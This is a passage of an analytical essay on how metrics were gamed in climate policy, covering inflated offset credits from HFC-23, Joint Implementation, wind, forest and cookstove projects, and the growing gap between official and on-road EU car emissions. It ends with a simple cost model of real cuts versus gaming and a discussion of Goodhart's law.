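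The auditors did little to stop this. The original project plans stated that the sites already destroyed part of their HFC-23, but the revised documents stated that they had destroyed none. A different auditing firm confirmed each version. In some periods the sites also reported destroying more HFC-23 than they had generated, and the auditor, Bureau Veritas, did not flag it.

The CDM's limits, although plants gamed them, had therefore been holding back something much worse.

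### Did the HFC-23 credits still represent real cuts?

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, argue that critics overlooked some real emissions cuts that earned no credits. Each plant's baseline stayed fixed for years while the refrigerant market grew. A plant that would have expanded anyway destroyed all its waste gas but received credits only up to its old level.

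Munnings and colleagues estimated how much HFC-23 was credited wrongly and how much was destroyed without credit at 12 plants, using three projections of what the plants would have emitted without the CDM. In the middle projection, the two errors nearly cancel, with 5,926 tonnes credited wrongly and 5,941 tonnes destroyed without credit. In the low projection, the credits raised emissions by about 118 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, while in the high projection they cut emissions by about 503 million tonnes.

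The range is so wide that the result depends on which projection is used. The middle projection applies one expert's estimate of how fast a single plant could grow to each plant's 2002 emissions. It therefore assumes that year's waste rates and doesn't account for the much lower rates that two plants reached when they had no credits to earn. The high projection uses the growth of the whole industry, including new factories that could not join the scheme. The low one assumes that plants would gradually have started destroying the gas without being paid, but Munnings and colleagues know of no plant in a developing country that did so outside the CDM. Their paper shows only that the credits may have balanced out.

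Even without adjusting for this kind of offsetting error, Probst and colleagues estimate that 68% of HFC-23 credits represent real emission cuts. That figure comes from a handful of plants, but it is by far the highest of the six project types they assess. Without credits, the plants would have released the gas, because destroying it costs money and brings in no other revenue. Inflating their waste rates earned the plants some false credits, but they still cut emissions.

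The EU's ban risked increasing emissions for the same reason. Munnings and colleagues warned that plants leaving the CDM might release about 112 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year.

### Joint Implementation and the spare allowances

In theory, JI had a strong safeguard against bad credits. Each country with a Kyoto target held allowances equal to its emissions budget and had to cancel one for every credit it issued. If a credit was false, the country would have to cut a tonne elsewhere to stay within its budget, so its government had good reason to be strict.

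But several countries had targets far above their expected emissions, which left them with many spare allowances they could cancel at no cost. About 95% of the 872 million JI credits came from such countries, and 97% went through a track in which the host government approved projects without international oversight.

Kollmuss and colleagues, in a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, randomly sampled 60 Joint Implementation (JI) projects and judged whether each had needed the credits to go ahead. They looked at when the project started, when it first sought approval, and what evidence it gave of financial or other barriers. The claim that a project needed the credits was implausible for 73% of the credits and questionable for another 12%. They conclude that JI may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes and undermined the EU carbon market's target by about 400 million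 tonnes.

Kollmuss and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements rest on incomplete documents. But in many cases the dates alone cast doubt on the credits. Thirty Ukrainian gas-network projects began between 2003 and 2006, and most received their first official endorsement only in 2012. Credits can hardly have motivated investments that companies had made six or more years earlier.

The totals are also hard to believe. The gas-distribution projects claimed to save 14.3 million tonnes a year, but Ukraine's total reported emissions from gas distribution were about 10.5 million. For the claim to be true, emissions would have been more than twice as high without the projects. The largest group of projects, with 26% of all JI credits, removed coal from Ukrainian waste heaps to stop them catching fire. Their combined figures implied that the heaps supplied around 30% of the country's coal.

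Bureau Veritas audited projects that generated 78% of JI credits. In the sample, 77% of the projects it approved made implausible claims, compared with 12% of those approved by other auditors. Some of that gap may reflect timing, since the firm's market share grew late in the scheme, when many of the Ukrainian projects applied. Still, auditors had little to fear, because the UN body that accredited them did not monitor their work on the nationally approved track.

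JI also produced good credits. Kollmuss and colleagues rate 97% of Germany's as high-quality. Across the scheme, the best large projects were those that destroyed nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants. The plants had no other reason to destroy the gas, and most of those in Western Europe had to use a strict baseline based on European regulations instead of their own past emissions.

### Wind farms that developers would have built anyway

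A wind farm's owner can report its output honestly, use an accurate figure for the coal power it replaces, and still earn credits that represent no cut in emissions, because the farm is not additional, meaning it would have been built without the credits.

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 1,000 wind farms in India, some with CDM credits and some without, to test whether the credited farms would have been built anyway. If developers built a farm without credits on a less windy site further from an electrical substation, they would very likely have built a better-placed farm without credits too. Calel and colleagues estimate that at least 52% of the credits went to these better-placed farms. The method catches only the obvious cases, so the true share could be higher. It could also misjudge a farm with a hidden cost, such as a land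 dispute, though there would have to be many such farms to account for half the credits.

In an earlier version of the study, Calel and colleagues noted that people had expected the CDM to expand wind power significantly in India, so the country was not an obviously bad place for the scheme.

Chan and Huenteler's study of Chinese wind farms, which Probst and colleagues include in their review, found no significant evidence that the 1,494 farms with CDM funding were less profitable than those without it. This is probably because wind farms earn most of their money from electricity. Income from credits is smaller and less predictable, so it rarely decides whether a bank will lend.

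### Forests and cookstoves

In California's forest programme, a developer can profit from the baseline without falsifying anything. The programme often sets the baseline at the average amount of carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. Suppose the average is 100 tonnes and an owner's forest already holds 140 because it has never been logged much. The owner can claim credits for the extra 40 tonnes without changing how they manage the forest. Owners with below-average forests have much less reason to apply.

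Stapp and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, examined 90 American projects and found that the owners who enrolled had been logging less than average for decades. Over the first five years, the projects as a whole showed no significant change compared with similar land outside the programme, although some investment companies reduced their harvests. A second team reached the same result for 16 projects in California.

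Developers of tropical forest projects set a baseline by predicting how much forest would disappear without protection, usually from past deforestation in a reference area they choose. A reference area with heavy logging produces a high baseline. In studies from 2020 and 2023, West and colleagues replaced these predictions with the deforestation they observed in comparable areas outside the projects. By the review's calculation, their results imply that only 8.2% of the credits were real. Results from Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, who used other methods on a partly different set of projects, imply 42%.

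Much of the gap between the two teams' figures comes from their choice of projects. For the 26 projects they both studied, the shares are 10.5% and 18.5%. But their estimates for individual projects match only loosely, with a correlation of 0.4. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that the credits were heavily inflated overall, but much less confident about which projects deserved theirs. Comparison areas are also estimates, and the results are very sensitive to how a team selects them.

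Neither team checked how much carbon the protected forests contain. Another study of 12 projects found that developers' carbon figures were 23–30% higher than those in the scientific literature.

Cookstove projects give households more efficient stoves and claim credits for the wood they save. In one Indian project, researchers randomly chose which of 187 households would receive a new stove. About 40% of the recipients kept using their old stove as well, and households with and without new stoves burned similar amounts of wood. The researchers suspect that some families also cooked larger meals. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the savings for 51 stove projects and found that only about 11% of the claimed reductions were likely to be real. Many projects relied on occasional surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants to hear.

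### How much of the total was real?

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The credits involved come to 972 million, about a fifth of all those issued.

| Project type | Real share of credits | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Plants produced extra waste gas |
| Tropical forest protection | 25% | Developers predicted too much deforestation |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Plants produced extra waste gas |
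| Cookstoves | 11% | Developers overstated stove use and wood savings |
| Wind power in China | No significant effect | Farms did not need the credits |
| Forest management in the US | No significant effect | Owners already logged less than average |

They conclude that less than 16% of the credits represent real reductions. (Their totals give slightly more: they judge 812 million credits to be false, which leaves 16.5%.)

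The figure is an average over the projects researchers happened to study, so it depends heavily on the mix. HFC-23 plants in the CDM received a total of about 540 million credits, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. The review can have included only a minority of those credits. If it had counted them all at 68%, the overall share would be about a third. The review also treats statistically insignificant effects as zero, which could hide small real cuts.

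The estimate is also too generous because it checks only part of the calculation for some project types and doesn't account for double counting or the risk that a protected forest later burns down. One study of 57 forest projects found that developers had received 26.5% more credits than they should have after a proper allowance for such losses.

The review is not fully independent of the studies it combines, because its co-authors include West, Schneider and Gill-Wiehl, whose work supplies much of the evidence on tropical forests, industrial gases and cookstoves. The wind study and the randomised stove trial come from other teams, but their results are no more favourable to the credits.

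Deliberate manipulation did not always do the most damage. HFC-23 plants manipulated their output and waste rates, yet most of their credits still represented real cuts in emissions. It took no manipulation to make credits from wind farms and American forests nearly meaningless, because the rules let in projects that changed nothing.

### Better rules and new buyers

Some programmes have responded by excluding the weakest projects. Verra and the Gold Standard no longer accept wind farms in most countries. The Global Carbon Council, a newer programme, still accepts them, so developers turned away by one programme may be able to go to another.

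Others have improved the measurement. One Gold Standard method for cookstoves directly meters stove or fuel use, and Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found that it had the lowest risk of excess credits. A newer CDM method probably grants nitric acid plants fewer credits than their emission cuts justify.

A strict baseline works well when cutting emissions is very cheap. HFC-23 plants could give up many of their credits and still make a large profit. Munnings and colleagues caution that other kinds of project might drop out if they received less credit than they deserved, which could leave the scheme with projects that cost their owners nothing because they were going ahead anyway. Malte Toetzke, one of the review's authors, therefore wants to reserve credits for projects that are hard to finance otherwise. In a statement from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024), Toetzke argued that this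 would also raise the price of credits and push companies to cut more of their own emissions.

Most of the evidence behind the low success rates concerns older rules, so those rates don't show how well these reforms work. The Indian wind data end in 2013, and the JI study covers credits for 2008–2012. Probst and colleagues did their main search for studies in August 2022, though they added some later work.

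Demand may grow before the reforms have a long record. Probst and colleagues expect new buyers to include airlines, which have an international offsetting scheme, and countries that trade reductions under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement. Trading under Article 6 could have the same weakness that ruined JI. Countries propose their own targets under the agreement, and Kollmuss and colleagues warned before it was adopted that a country with an easy target would have little reason to check the credits it sells. A target can also become easy by accident, for example after a recession.

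The EU would be a large buyer if it admits all 260 million credits in the Commission's reform proposal. Those credits would represent about 42 million tonnes of real cuts at the review's average of 16%, or about 177 million at the HFC-23 rate. The 2011 ban is a precedent for refusing whole categories of credit. But the Commission adopted the ban a year after the CDM's board had suspended the method, and let firms keep using the credits for almost two more years.

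## How much of the fall in official car emissions was real?

Unlike an offset baseline, a car's official CO2 figure is measured, but the manufacturer prepares the test car. For about a decade, European carmakers improved their test results much faster than they cut emissions on the road.

### The limit and the test

A 2009 law, proposed by the European Commission in 2007, limited the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars to 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre (g/km). The limit covered 65% of a maker's sales in 2012 and all of them from 2015. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation*, calculates that a maker whose new cars averaged 146 g/km, the 2007 figure, would have owed a fine of €1,280 per car. The average car cost €22,250.

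The limit was looser for heavy cars, because the law adjusted each car's figure for weight before averaging:

adjusted emissions = measured emissions − 0.046 × (weight in kg − 1,370)

A 1,650 kg SUV gets nearly 13 g/km taken off its emissions figure, while a 1,250 kg compact car has 5.5 g/km added. Germany, whose firms make heavy cars, wanted a larger adjustment, while France and Italy wanted none.

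The measurements came from a test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A professional driver drove the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds while instruments captured the exhaust. In a separate test, engineers let the car coast to a stop to measure its air resistance.

Carmakers paid the companies that ran these tests, and the rules gave carmakers a lot of freedom. They could remove optional equipment to make the test car lighter, take off its side mirrors and roof rack, tape over the seams in its bodywork and over-inflate its tyres. They could also tune the engine to the known sequence of speeds. Most of this exploited loopholes, but some carmakers went further and installed software that ran the engine differently during the test. Volkswagen's scandal involved such software, though it was used to hide nitrogen oxide emissions rather than CO2.

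### The growing gap

Researchers measure the gap as the percentage by which a car's emissions on the road exceed its official figure. Some gap would exist even without gaming, because the test leaves the air conditioning off and nobody drives exactly like the test cycle. A constant gap would do little harm, since if road emissions were always 10% above the official figure, a 20% cut in the official figure would still mean a 20% cut on the road.

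Official figures overstate the cut in emissions when the gap between official and road emissions grows. If a car's official figure falls from 150 to 120 g/km while the gap grows from 10% to 35%, its road emissions fall only from 165 to 162 g/km. That is a cut of less than 2%, compared with the official 20%.

The longest record comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. ICCT (2016) put the gap between official and on-road emissions at about 9% for new cars in 2001 and 42% in 2015, and concluded that less than half of the reported cuts had happened on the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (ICCT, 2019), which combined 15 data sources covering 1.3 million cars, gave 8% for 2001 and 39% for 2017. The ICCT's latest report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), gives only 4% for 2001 and 37% for 2016, probably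 because its figures come from a single German website where drivers log their fuel use. The level of the gap differs between the three reports, but in each it grew by 31 to 33 percentage points.

Some of the growth in the gap may have causes other than gaming. T&E, a European campaign group for cleaner transport, estimated that exploiting flexibilities in the test accounted for 5 percentage points of the gap in 2002, 15 in 2010 and 24 in 2014. It attributed smaller amounts to equipment that stayed off during the test and to technology that saves more fuel in the laboratory than on the road.

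### How carmakers met the limit

Carmakers could comply by changing their prices to sell more of their cleaner models, making their cars smaller, making them more efficient, or gaming the test. Reynaert studied how much each contributed, using data on cars sold in seven European countries from 1998 to 2011. Average official emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011, from 147 to 126 g/km.

Reynaert fitted this equation:

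log(emissions) = year effect + η × log(characteristics) + error

The characteristics are weight, size and horsepower, and η describes how emissions vary with them. The year effect gives the change in emissions for cars with the same characteristics. Cars became slightly heavier and more powerful after 2007, and the equation predicts that without better technology their average emissions would not have changed. So neither smaller cars nor a shift towards cleaner models explains the fall, and all of it shows up as apparent technical progress.

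Reynaert ran the same regression on road emissions, estimated from Dutch fuel purchases, to find out how much of this progress was real. After 2007, the official emissions of comparable cars fell 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before, but their road emissions fell only about 0.7 points a year faster. Reynaert concludes that 30% of the extra progress was real and 70% was gaming.

Reynaert also applies the 70% to the whole fall in official emissions, which exaggerates the gaming. In the same regressions, the official emissions of comparable cars fell by an average of 3.9% a year after 2007, while their road emissions fell by 1.5% a year, so nearly 40% of the official improvement was real. But road emissions had already been falling by 0.7% to 1% a year before the limit, so the policy can account for only part of the real improvement.

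Several governments also began taxing cars by their official emissions after 2007. To isolate the effect of the EU limit, Reynaert simulated the car market with and without it. In the simulation, the limit cut real emissions by about 5%, on top of a 6% improvement assumed to happen anyway. Because of that assumption, it is fairer to compare the 5% with the 12.6% cut the simulation predicts without gaming than with the 18% target. The 70% share of gaming is an input to the simulation, so the results can't confirm it.

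Reynaert partly blames the weight adjustment, which made it harder to comply by selling more small cars. In the simulation, a limit of 130 g/km for every car cuts emissions by almost 12%, but that scenario assumes no gaming, and without gaming the weight-based limit does slightly better. The simulations therefore support blaming weak enforcement much more than blaming the weight adjustment. Reynaert cites a European Parliament inquiry which found that France, Germany and Italy had evidence of the gap between test and road emissions but did not investigate it properly.

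The real cut in emissions was small and expensive. Car buyers and manufacturers lost about €265 for every tonne of CO2 avoided, while Reynaert valued the climate benefit at €28 a tonne.

### Twenty-four million visits to the pump

*Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) uses road data from a Dutch fuel-card company, whose customers entered their odometer reading at the pump when they paid. If a driver bought 45 litres after driving 671 km, the car had used about 6.7 litres per 100 km. If its official figure was 5 litres, the gap between road and official consumption would be 34%.

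After removing unreliable entries, Reynaert and Sallee had 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers. The gap was 10–15% for models released before the policy, about 30% for 2012 models and more than 45% for 2014 models. They estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other motorists. That would make the gap larger in every year but would not make it grow. The gap also grew when Reynaert and Sallee compared versions of the same model and accounted for the month, fuel type and distance driven. The Dutch research institute TNO (2025) found that data from the same fuel cards agree with newer readings from meters inside cars.

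The evidence that gaming caused the increase is indirect. Every carmaker faced the limit, so there was no unregulated group for comparison. Reynaert and Sallee infer gaming from the timing and from the lack of a plausible alternative explanation.

### Why buyers might gain

Reynaert and Sallee show that gaming fuel ratings hurts buyers when there is no emission limit. The manufacturer then games the rating only to make the car look more efficient, which lets it charge more. Buyers who believe the false rating spend more on fuel than they expected, and some choose the wrong car.

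Under a binding limit, an honest manufacturer has to add expensive technology or raise the prices of its thirstier models to steer customers away from them. Gaming avoids these costs, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers. If buyers believe the ratings, their gain from a little more gaming is roughly:

gain = ρ × cost of a real improvement − extra fuel cost − loss from choosing the wrong car

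Here ρ is the share of its savings from gaming that the manufacturer passes on to buyers. Suppose a real improvement would have added €500 to the cost of making a car and saved its owner €300 in fuel. If ρ is 0.8, gaming makes the car €400 cheaper but adds €300 to the owner's fuel bill, so the buyer gains €100, before counting any loss from choosing the wrong car. If the improvement would have cost only €300, the car would be €240 cheaper and the buyer would lose at least €60.

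Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch car market of 2007 with a limit that required a 5% cut, assuming that buyers believed every rating. If manufacturers gamed the whole 5% instead of selling a cleaner mix of cars, buyers gained €232 per household through prices and lost €17 through poor choices, a net gain of €215. Without a limit, the same amount of gaming cost them €24 per household.

How much buyers gain from gaming depends heavily on how strict the limit is and how manufacturers would otherwise have complied. Buyers gained €16 when the required cut was 3% and €615 when it was 10%. If honest manufacturers would have used better technology instead of shifting sales, the gain was between €73 and €126. If that technology would have saved buyers more in fuel than it added to the price, gaming cost them €375. Gaming also hurts buyers when the government taxes fuel instead of limiting emissions,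 since a false rating doesn't reduce the tax.

All these figures exclude climate damage. Buyers gained by escaping a rule that was meant to benefit everyone else. In the main simulation, gaming cancelled the required 5% emissions cut, and sales were about 4.6% higher than under honest compliance, partly because buyers thought the cars were cheaper to run.

Competition also pushes companies to game. A manufacturer that stayed honest while all its rivals gamed lost 10% of its profits without a limit and 16% with one. This may help explain why the gap grew at every major carmaker.

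### A new test, and meters inside cars

In September 2017, the EU began replacing the old test with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is closer to normal driving. All new cars have had to be tested this way since 2020. According to the European Commission, national authorities must now also check the official figures by testing cars already in use.

The new test, WLTP, closed much of the gap between official and real-world emissions. According to Díaz and colleagues, earlier ICCT studies of German drivers' records found a gap of only about 8% for WLTP cars in 2018. The gap then began to grow again, and ICCT (2024) put it at 14.1% for 2022, although the 2026 report, using data from the same website, gives 11–12% for 2021–2023.

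Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have carried a meter that records their fuel use and distance travelled, so regulators no longer have to rely on volunteers for this data. Garages read the meters during repairs and maintenance, and since 2023 inspectors have also read them during periodic inspections, if the owner agrees. Manufacturers and national governments send the data to the Commission.

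These meters show a gap of 18% for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023, including hybrids that cannot be plugged in. For plug-in hybrids, the gap rose from 265% to 401%, which means the 2023 cars emitted about five times their official figure. The 2023 numbers cover only 13% of new combustion cars and 16% of new plug-in hybrids, so later readings may change them somewhat.

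In September 2026, T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* analysed the European Environment Agency's latest dataset, which contains 9.9 million vehicles registered between 2021 and 2024. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 had an average official figure of 24 g/km but emitted 145 g/km on the road, only 14% less than the 169 g/km of ordinary combustion cars.

Most of the plug-in gap arises because the rules overestimate how much people drive on electricity. The official figure averages a car's emissions with a charged battery and with an empty one, weighted by the utility factor, which is the share of driving that regulators expect people to do mainly on electricity. For 2021–2023, T&E found that the rules assumed 84% but the real share was 27%. Suppose a car emits 170 g/km on its engine and nothing on electricity. Its official figure would be 0.16 × 170,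 or 27 g/km, but its real average would be 0.73 × 170, or 124 g/km. Real plug-ins emit even more because the engine also runs at times during mainly electric driving, when they emit an average of 68 g/km.

Manufacturers could benefit from this without falsifying a test. The EU lowered the utility factor in 2025 and plans to lower it again in 2027, but the data only cover cars registered up to 2024, so the effect isn't visible yet. According to newmobility.news (2026), carmakers want to cancel the 2027 change, and a draft before the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. T&E expected Parliament to vote in November 2026.

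The meters also don't yet affect whether a manufacturer complies. EU law requires the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could stop the gap from growing by using the data to adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030. Díaz and colleagues want the adjustments to start as early as 2027.

### How much was real

Díaz and colleagues also used the gap to estimate the real emissions of all new cars. The official average fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023 and the real one by 15%, so a little over half of the fall was real. That share is higher than under the old test, but nearly all of the real fall came from battery-electric cars. Among cars with a combustion engine, including plug-ins, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by only 1%.

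| Study | Cars | Real share of the official improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reynaert | Comparable cars, 2008–2011 | About 40% |
| Reynaert and Sallee | Models released under the policy, up to 2014 | About 35% |
| Díaz and colleagues | All new cars, 2018–2023 | About 54% |
| Díaz and colleagues | New cars with a combustion engine, 2018–2023 | About 6% |

A battery-electric car has no exhaust, so its official figure of zero is also correct on the road. The power stations that charge it emit CO2, but most of them are covered by the EU carbon market. Reynaert noted that the limits approved for 2021–2030 were too strict for combustion engines to meet, which gave manufacturers a reason to sell cars whose tailpipe figure they could not game. This kind of progress depends on electric sales. The EEA reported that when the battery-electric share of new cars slipped from 15.5% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024,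 the official average rose slightly, from 106.4 to 106.8 g/km.

### Could buyers still use the figures to compare cars?

Official ratings can be far too low and still rank cars correctly if manufacturers understate every car's emissions by a similar percentage. This seems to be roughly what happened with petrol and diesel cars under the old test. Reynaert and Sallee found that the average gap between official and on-road figures grew a lot, but the spread of gaps between models did not. The limit applied to the average across a manufacturer's cars, so manufacturers had a reason to game every model, and a trick that worked on one test car would usually work on others.

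The figures were therefore still a rough guide to which petrol or diesel car used less fuel, though not to how much it would use. They were little help in comparing cars with similar ratings. A car rated at 120 g/km with a gap of 35% and a car rated at 116 g/km with a gap of 40% both emit about 162 g/km on the road.

Plug-in hybrids were an exception to this pattern. Laboratory tests rated them 75% cleaner than petrol and diesel cars, but they were only 19% cleaner on the road, according to T&E's analysis of 2021–2023 cars, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*. The official figures could therefore easily rate an individual plug-in as cleaner than a petrol car that emitted less. For example, a petrol car rated at 120 g/km that exceeds its rating by 19% emits about 143 g/km on the road. That is slightly less than the average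 2024 plug-in emits, even though the plug-in's official figure is 24 g/km.

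## What separates the metrics that survived gaming from those that did not?

HFC-23 plants cheated more than American forest owners or wind farm developers did, yet far more of their credits represented real emission cuts. The amount of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how much gaming weakens a metric. More depends on how cheaply a firm can improve the number without improving anything else, and on what the better number allows someone to do.

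### Real cuts or gaming

Suppose a rule requires a firm to show an improvement of T units. The firm can supply it through real cuts (a) or gaming (g), so a + g = T. Both become harder the more the firm does:

total cost = (αa² + γg²) ÷ 2

Here α and γ set how steeply the two costs rise. One more unit of real cuts costs αa, and one more unit of gaming costs γg. The firm moves effort towards whichever is cheaper until αa = γg. Replacing g with T − a then gives:

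a = γT ÷ (α + γ)

Suppose T is 10 and α is 1. If gaming is expensive (γ = 4), the firm makes 8 units of real cuts and games the other 2. If gaming is cheap (γ = 0.25), the firm makes 2 units of real cuts and games the other 8. Honest compliance would cost 50 in either case, so gaming saves the firm 10 when it is expensive and 40 when it is cheap.

The real share, γ ÷ (α + γ), does not depend on the requirement T, so a stricter rule still increases real cuts unless gaming is free. Doubling T to 20 doubles the real cuts, to 16 units when gaming is expensive or 4 when it is cheap. But raising T is a wasteful way to get real cuts. To get 8 real units when gaming is cheap, the regulator has to require 40, and the firm spends 32 on real cuts and 128 on gaming. If a better test or tougher checks raised γ to 4, the same 8 units would cost the firm 40 in total.

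This is a simplified version of Reynaert and Sallee's model for cars. They estimate that about 35% of the official improvement was real, which would put γ at a little over half of α, between the two examples.

The formula assumes that gaming costs rise smoothly, but often they don't. Reynaert and Sallee treat gaming as mostly a fixed cost, because a manufacturer prepares one test car but has to fit better technology to every car it sells. With N cars, the formula becomes a = γT ÷ (Nα + γ). A firm with γ = 4 that makes 8 units of real cuts when N is 1 makes only 2 when N is 16. They note that gaming costs could grow with sales, for instance if legal penalties do, which would protect the rule against gaming by large firms.

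When firms can commit fraud, a stricter rule can lead to fewer real emissions cuts. Forging a laboratory report costs about the same whether it lowers a plant's reported emissions by 5% or 20%. For example, if a firm can fake a cut of any size for 60, and the required cut T is 10 units, honest compliance costs 50 and the firm makes all 10 units of real cuts. If the regulator raises T to 12, honest compliance costs 72, so the firm fakes the entire cut and makes no real ones.

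The cost of gaming includes the risk of punishment, which depends on how many other firms are gaming. American regulators forced Volkswagen to take its non-compliant diesels off the market quickly. Reynaert and Sallee doubt that regulators could have done this if most new cars had shared the fault, and they suspect that European carmakers felt safer because their competitors were gaming too. If so, γ falls as gaming spreads.

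### When a false tonne lets someone else emit

In the model, emissions still fall by 2 units even when gaming is easy. Gamed offset credits, however, can raise total emissions because the buyer uses them to emit more.

If firms under a cap of 100 tonnes use 20 one-tonne credits to exceed it, they emit 120 tonnes. If 16% of the credits are real, the average that Probst and colleagues found, the credited projects cut 3.2 tonnes. Net emissions are then 116.8 tonnes, 16.8 more than under the cap alone. In general, C credits with a real share r add C × (1 − r) tonnes. At the HFC-23 rate of 68%, the 20 credits would add 6.4 tonnes. Even if every credit were real, the total would not change, so a crediting scheme lowers emissions only if it issues fewer credits than the tonnes it cuts.

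A cap with bad credits can therefore be worse than the same cap without credits, but it may still be better than no cap at all. If the firms would otherwise have emitted 130 tonnes, the cap with its bad credits saves 13.2 tonnes. Governments may also accept a tighter cap because credits make it cheaper to meet. If they would have set the cap at 120 tonnes without credits, the 3.2 tonnes of real cuts are a gain. A company that buys bad credits voluntarily, with no intention of cutting its own emissions, wastes its money but doesn't increase total emissions.

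Emissions caps and fleet averages share this problem with offsets. If plants in a carbon market capped at 100 tonnes hide 5 tonnes of emissions, they free 5 allowances for others to use, and total emissions can reach 105 tonnes. Under a fleet-average limit of 95 g/km, a plug-in hybrid rated at 24 g/km lets its manufacturer sell another car rated at 166, because the two average 95. If regulators rated the plug-in at the 145 g/km it emits on the road, the other car could emit no more than 45.

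### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The model covers firms that deliberately game a metric, but a metric can also fail without anyone gaming it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can fail, which need different fixes.

The simplest kind is *regressional*. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the highest scores tend to be ones that error has raised. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. If credit projects differed as much in random error as in real quality, we would expect a project that scored 10 points above average to be only 5 points better than average. A regulator who knows the size of the error can discount every score accordingly.

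In an *extremal* failure, pressure on a metric pushes people into situations where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The laboratory figure, for example, was a rough but usable guide to petrol and diesel cars. The reward for low figures drew manufacturers towards plug-in hybrids, for which the figure was badly wrong.

A *causal* failure happens when the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that the wind changes. The carbon record has no clear example, because in each case someone other than the regulator stood to profit from breaking the link.

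That makes most carbon failures *adversarial*. One variety is the cobra effect, named after a historically doubtful story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the reward. The HFC-23 plants did much the same when they produced extra waste gas to be paid for destroying it. In another variety, people study the metric and then choose what to submit. A Californian owner of an unusually carbon-rich forest had a strong incentive to enrol because of an error in the regional baseline, even though the owner hadn't caused the error.

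Marking down every score works badly against this kind of selection because the projects that drop out may be the ones that needed the money, as Munnings and colleagues warned. If so, the average quality of the remaining projects falls, and the discount is again too small.

### Effort in the wrong place

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a related problem in pay schemes, where a worker divides limited attention among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Critics of paying teachers by test results, for example, feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. The model supports this concern, implying that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when one task can be measured well.

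A metric can also be worse than none when its numbers are accurate but it leaves out some of the harm. Plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23, but the credits ignored the damage that the refrigerant they made did to the ozone layer. A carbon price that stops at a border has the same weakness, because emissions can move to places it doesn't cover. *Under what conditions and why is carbon pricing effective?*, a synthesis of 80 evaluations, lists this leakage among the ways in which carbon prices reduced emissions in the short term, alongside fuel switching, efficiency and lower output.

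In a model by the economist George Baker, which Holmstrom and Milgrom summarise, the worker misallocates effort because the measure responds to different things from the goal. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) draws on the same work to argue that employers can't fix this by paying more for the poorly measured part of a job, since that encourages more gaming. For regulators, this means that a close match between a metric and real emissions before a rule takes effect is weak evidence that the match will last. The gap between European cars' official and real-world emissions was small and fairly stable before 2007, when no policy depended on the ratings, but nobody could tell from that how the gap would change once every gram was worth money.

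### Measured quantities and estimated ones

One condition for surviving gaming may be that a metric counts something observable instead of comparing it with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Forest credits allow a direct test because they use both kinds of figure. Satellites show how much forest a project lost, and the developer predicts how much it would have lost without protection.

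*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 tropical projects. Thirty-six of the projects had reduced deforestation, but together they claimed 10.7 times the savings that the independent estimates supported, so about 9% of the claimed savings were real. The earlier review by Probst and colleagues put that share at 25%.

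For 17 projects, the researchers could trace where the excess came from. The developers claimed to have saved 0.95% of the forest a year, against an independent estimate of 0.18%. Swinfield and colleagues started from the lower figure and put the developers' inputs back one at a time:

| Developers' input put back | Estimated saving per year | Change as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | – |
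| Forest loss inside the project | 0.20% | +2% |
| Choice of reference area | 0.64% | +57% |
| Forest maps applied to the reference area | 0.35% | −38% |
| Forecast of future losses | 0.95% | +78% |

The measured part of the credit was nearly accurate, and almost all the exaggeration came from the counterfactual, the estimate of what would have happened without the project. The reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had already lost more forest. In one Peruvian case, it took about 14 hours on average to reach the reference area and 25 to reach the project.

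The split between reference areas and forecasts is uncertain. Project documents didn't report forest loss in the reference areas, so the researchers had to infer it, and most of the individual steps are not statistically significant in such a small sample. Several co-authors also wrote the evaluations that the study combines. Industry critics had said the independent satellite data missed deforestation, but inside the projects those data showed more deforestation than the developers' own maps did.

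The largest claims were the least reliable. The average project overstated its savings about fourfold, but the total was overstated nearly 11-fold because a few huge issuers exceeded that average by a wide margin. Without the nine largest issuers, the total was overstated fourfold. Scores that depend on a freely chosen baseline behave like the long-tailed errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about, where the highest scores come from the largest errors.

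Relying on an estimated counterfactual doesn't always ruin a metric. With HFC-23, it was safe to assume that plants would otherwise have released the gas, and the problem was how much of it they produced. For four forest projects, one of the approved methods gave baselines reasonably close to the independent estimates. The harm came from letting developers choose among methods when a higher baseline earned them more.

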